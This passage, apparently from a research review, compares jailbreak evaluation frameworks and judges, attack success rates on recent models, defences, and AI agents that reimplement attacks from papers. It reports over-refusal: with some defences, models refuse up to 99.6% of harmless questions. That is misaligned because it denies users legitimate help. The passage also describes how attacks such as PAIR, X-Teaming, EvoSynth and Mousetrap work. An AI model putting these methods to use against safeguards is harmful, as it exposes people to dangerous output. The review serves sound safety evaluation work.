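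Zhou and colleagues do not report what share of AdvBench queries each model answered without an attack, so it is difficult to say how much of Mistral 7B's 88% was due to the attacks. Maple and colleagues, by contrast, sent each request both plain and disguised. Across their eight models, the rate of unsafe responses was 11.1% for plain requests and 18.7% under attack, so the rate for plain requests was already more than half the rate under attack.

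### Have judges improved?

There are now better-tested judges, though the best results still depend on the data. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, using the same language model for the five that needed one. The first has 400 responses from Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all models in EasyJailbreak's comparison. The second has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and is harder because it leaves out refusals.

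The most accurate judge was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The team that developed JADES also built the first dataset, which could have favoured it, but it came first on the other set as well. Its accuracy is similar to GPT-4 Turbo's 93.5% in Zhou and colleagues' test, but the responses were different, so the comparison doesn't show whether judging has improved.

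Accuracy can also be misleading when most attacks fail. Only 73 of the 330 responses in the second set were real jailbreaks, so a judge that labeled every response a failed attack would have been 78% accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark, was 85.5% accurate on this set, but more than a third of the responses it counted as jailbreaks were not.

Large benchmarks still have trouble with this. The automated judges in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 examples but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues' group of judges missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Their full benchmark measured an unsafe response rate of 18.7%, which would be impossible if the judges had wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses throughout, so the error rates from their labelled sample don't seem to carry over either.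 They advise against treating their absolute rates as precise and instead grade each model against a reference system. That should cancel some of the error, but they acknowledge that it doesn't cancel errors that differ between models.

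## How does it compare with the frameworks that followed?

EasyJailbreak kept attracting users after its development had slowed. Its repository grew from 229 stars in about May 2024 to the 699 that Ecosyste.ms recorded in August 2025, and its open issues (bug reports, questions or requests not yet closed) rose from four to 16. By then the code hadn't changed for almost five months. The README still listed the same 12 recipes as the 2024 paper, so the toolkit doesn't seem to have gained any attacks since then. The code may have changed since August 2025.

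Three later frameworks, AISafetyLab, TeleAI-Safety and OpenRT, each include 11 of EasyJailbreak's 12 recipes, omitting only CodeChameleon, the Fudan group's own attack.

### What did the successors add?

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) added defences in *AISafetyLab*, a toolkit with 13 attacks, 16 defences and seven evaluators. They believe it was the first to bring various defences together. Its attack module has "mutate" and "select" parts that closely resemble EasyJailbreak's mutators and selectors.

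They ran every attack against every defence on Vicuna 7B, using 50 requests from HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark. They also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless questions that the model refused. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Average ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 35.1% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| RA-LLM | 11.8% | 93.2% |
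| Erase-and-Check | 23.1% | 99.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 5.2% |

With RA-LLM, the model refuses 93% of harmless questions, which makes it hardly usable, even though RA-LLM is among the best defences by ASR. The perplexity filter's effect depends heavily on the attack, so its average is misleading. It cut the ASR of GCG, which produces unreadable text, from 82% to 2%, but left DeepInception's at 70%. Prompt Guard, a classifier that screens inputs, blocked every attack with no apparent drawback, though it might do much worse against an attacker who designs prompts to get past it.

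Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) went further in *TeleAI-Safety*, which includes 19 attacks, 29 defences, 19 evaluation methods and its own set of 342 harmful requests. They also name RA-LLM as one of the strongest defences on Vicuna 7B, which shows why Zhang and colleagues' over-refusal test matters.

The large collection of evaluators is perhaps more useful, because it shows how much evaluators disagree. For PAIR on Vicuna 7B, GPTFUZZER's classifier measured an ASR of 29% and GPT-4 measured 96%. For MultiLingual, the classifier measured 95% and GPT-4 measured 28%. The classifier had come second in the Fudan team's test of five judges.

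*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) widened the range of attacks to 37, including some that use images, some that unfold over several turns of conversation, and some that use several AI agents working together. It also runs many attacks in parallel. OpenRT comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped build EasyJailbreak, though the two papers share no authors.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, focused on what to measure. They found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated attacks by success rate alone. Their own framework also records an attack's cost, how well it transfers between models, and its "stability". To measure stability, they run the attack repeatedly on each request, calculate each request's success rate, and take the standard deviation of those rates, with a low value meaning a stable attack. This definition is questionable because an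 attack that works half the time on every request would have a standard deviation of zero and count as perfectly stable, even though the result of any single run is unpredictable.

### Can the comparison tables be trusted?

In their table of frameworks, Wang and colleagues list EasyJailbreak as text-only and single-turn, with 11 attacks, and rate its configurability low and its extensibility medium. They give OpenRT the top rating in every column. Low configurability means the settings are hard-coded, and medium configurability means users have to change code. EasyJailbreak's README shows users choosing the models, dataset and components in a short Python script, which sounds closer to medium.

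Chen and colleagues' table has a similar problem. It says that EasyJailbreak has no self-developed methods, although the toolkit includes CodeChameleon.

Both tables come from papers presenting rival tools, and their columns suit those tools. OpenRT's table has no column for defences, and TeleAI-Safety's has none for images or multi-turn attacks. The tables are still useful for basic facts about EasyJailbreak's scope, but their ratings deserve less weight.

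The attack rankings also call for caution. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Morpheus, which they had developed themselves, had the highest average on closed models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the highest average went to EvoSynth, which several of them had helped invent. CodeChameleon's first place in EasyJailbreak's comparison fits the same pattern. New attacks may be better than old ones, but researchers also know best how to configure the attacks they invented.

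### Can AI agents rebuild the attacks?

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) address what they see as a weakness shared by EasyJailbreak, TeleAI-Safety and OpenRT. Engineers have to read each new paper, write the code and check it by hand. Attacks are therefore added weeks or months late, and the quality of each implementation depends on how well the engineer understood the paper. EasyJailbreak's unchanged list of recipes is consistent with this criticism.

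Jailbreak Foundry uses AI agents to implement attacks from papers. A planner turns the paper into a specification, and a coder writes a module from it. An auditor compares the two line by line and sends the module back if anything is missing or different. Once the auditor accepts the module, or the allowed rounds run out, the system tests it under conditions as close as possible to the paper's and compares the two success rates. If the module's rate is more than ten percentage points below the paper's, another agent gets one attempt to find and fix the fault.

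The team reproduced 30 attacks, taking 28 minutes each on average. The mean gap between the reproduced and published success rates was +0.26 points, but this understates the error because results that were too high cancel out results that were too low. The mean absolute gap was 5.7 points. (Recalculating it from the listed success rates gives 5.9, because three of the listed gaps don't quite match those rates.) Eighteen reproductions came within five points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than ten.

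The repair step also raises the mean, since it applies only to copies that fall short. The copy furthest from its published rate beat it by 20 points, partly because it retried more persistently, so it is a stronger attack but a less faithful copy.

A paper's text is often not enough to rebuild an attack. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared copies made from the text alone with copies that also used the inventors' code. The text-only copies averaged 66.5% and the others 86.3%, against a published average of 77.0%. This supports the Fudan team's complaint about missing code, but also means that any of their own recipes built from a description alone could differ substantially from the original.

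Fang and colleagues' figures also allow a rough check of EasyJailbreak's recipes for PAIR and ReNeLLM. EasyJailbreak's own paper has no such check. The published success rates on GPT-4 were 62.0% for PAIR and 58.9% for ReNeLLM, and Fang and colleagues' own versions reached 64.0% and 72.4%. In EasyJailbreak's comparison, the five optimisation attacks, including these two, averaged only 12% on GPT-4, so PAIR and ReNeLLM could have averaged at most about 30%, even if the other three never worked. EasyJailbreak's versions may be faulty, but the gap could also come from a different version of GPT-4, a different judge or fewer attempts.

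### What do the old attacks show on newer models?

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, and their results include nine of the 11 attacks from EasyJailbreak's comparison. In the table below, the first results column averages the individual rates for those nine attacks, including PAIR. X-Teaming uses several agents to plan and adapt a conversation, and EvoSynth uses agents to write and improve attack programs.

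| Model | Nine older attacks | PAIR | X-Teaming | EvoSynth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 13.0% | 47.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.1% | 38.5% | 75.5% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 74.5% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 36.6% | 80.0% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 71.4% | 78.0% | 91.0% | 100% |

The difference between GPT-4's 33% in 2024 and GPT-5.2's 14% does not show that OpenAI's models have become more than twice as safe, because the two tests were run differently. Wang and colleagues took their queries from HarmBench instead of AdvBench, and counted a response as a success only if their judge, GPT-4o mini, gave it the maximum score of 5. They also used a newer model to write the attacks, and their own versions of the attack code.

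Such differences can change the results a lot even when the model is the same. On GPT-5.1, Fang and colleagues measured a 0% success rate for both DeepInception and TAP, while Wang and colleagues measured 19.0% for DeepInception and 23.5% for TAP.

Changing only the judge can produce a larger gap. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a translation attack similar to MultiLingual in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Its average success rate over three models was 96.0% when they counted any response without a stock refusal as a success, and 2.7% when a language model scored the content. Many of the supposed successes were harmless. Of 50 responses from Vicuna 7B, 31 just translated the request back into English.

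Comparisons within OpenRT's results are more reliable because the queries and judge stay the same. On all five models in the table, X-Teaming and EvoSynth succeeded far more often than the average older attack. Higher token use doesn't fully explain this. GPTFUZZER used the most tokens of any attack on GPT-5.2, 9.4 million, but succeeded on only 11% of queries. X-Teaming succeeded on 75.5% with at most about a third as many tokens.

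An attack doesn't always need to adapt to its target, though. Mousetrap, a single-turn attack that hides the request in a chain of puzzles, succeeded on 97.5% of queries to GPT-5.2 but on none of those to Claude Haiku 4.5.

A low success rate for the older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, because developers have had years to train against them. The research organisation FAR.AI expects exact copies of public prompts to work less well because companies patch them, so its *AI Security Leaderboard* adapts the underlying techniques instead.

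### Tests of later models

Newer models have since replaced most of those in OpenRT's tests, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks remains. *aiXamine* (2026) includes three attacks that are also EasyJailbreak recipes and scores models from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 all scored at least 94 against JailBroken and Cipher. Against PAIR, which rewrites its prompt in response to the target's answers, they scored 96, 75, 38 and 20, respectively. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scored at least 99 on all three, so the advantage the Fudan team saw for closed models doesn't hold here.

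FAR.AI's July 2026 tests covered newer models but used only fixed attacks. The team combined 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of 500 expert-guided combinations, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

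Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, included adaptive attacks in tests of three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. He counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not tested |
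| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The rows aren't quite comparable, because Franco tried six fixed disguises on every request and counted each attempt separately. But even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 had involved different requests, the fixed disguises would have worked on only 1.0% of requests, far below TAP's 8.5%. The apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain, since Franco used a different attacker model for the later tests.

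FAR.AI's tests found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, but TAP, a method from 2023, still got harmful answers to 393 of Franco's requests. These results are compatible because an attack that works on 5% of requests falls far short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold.
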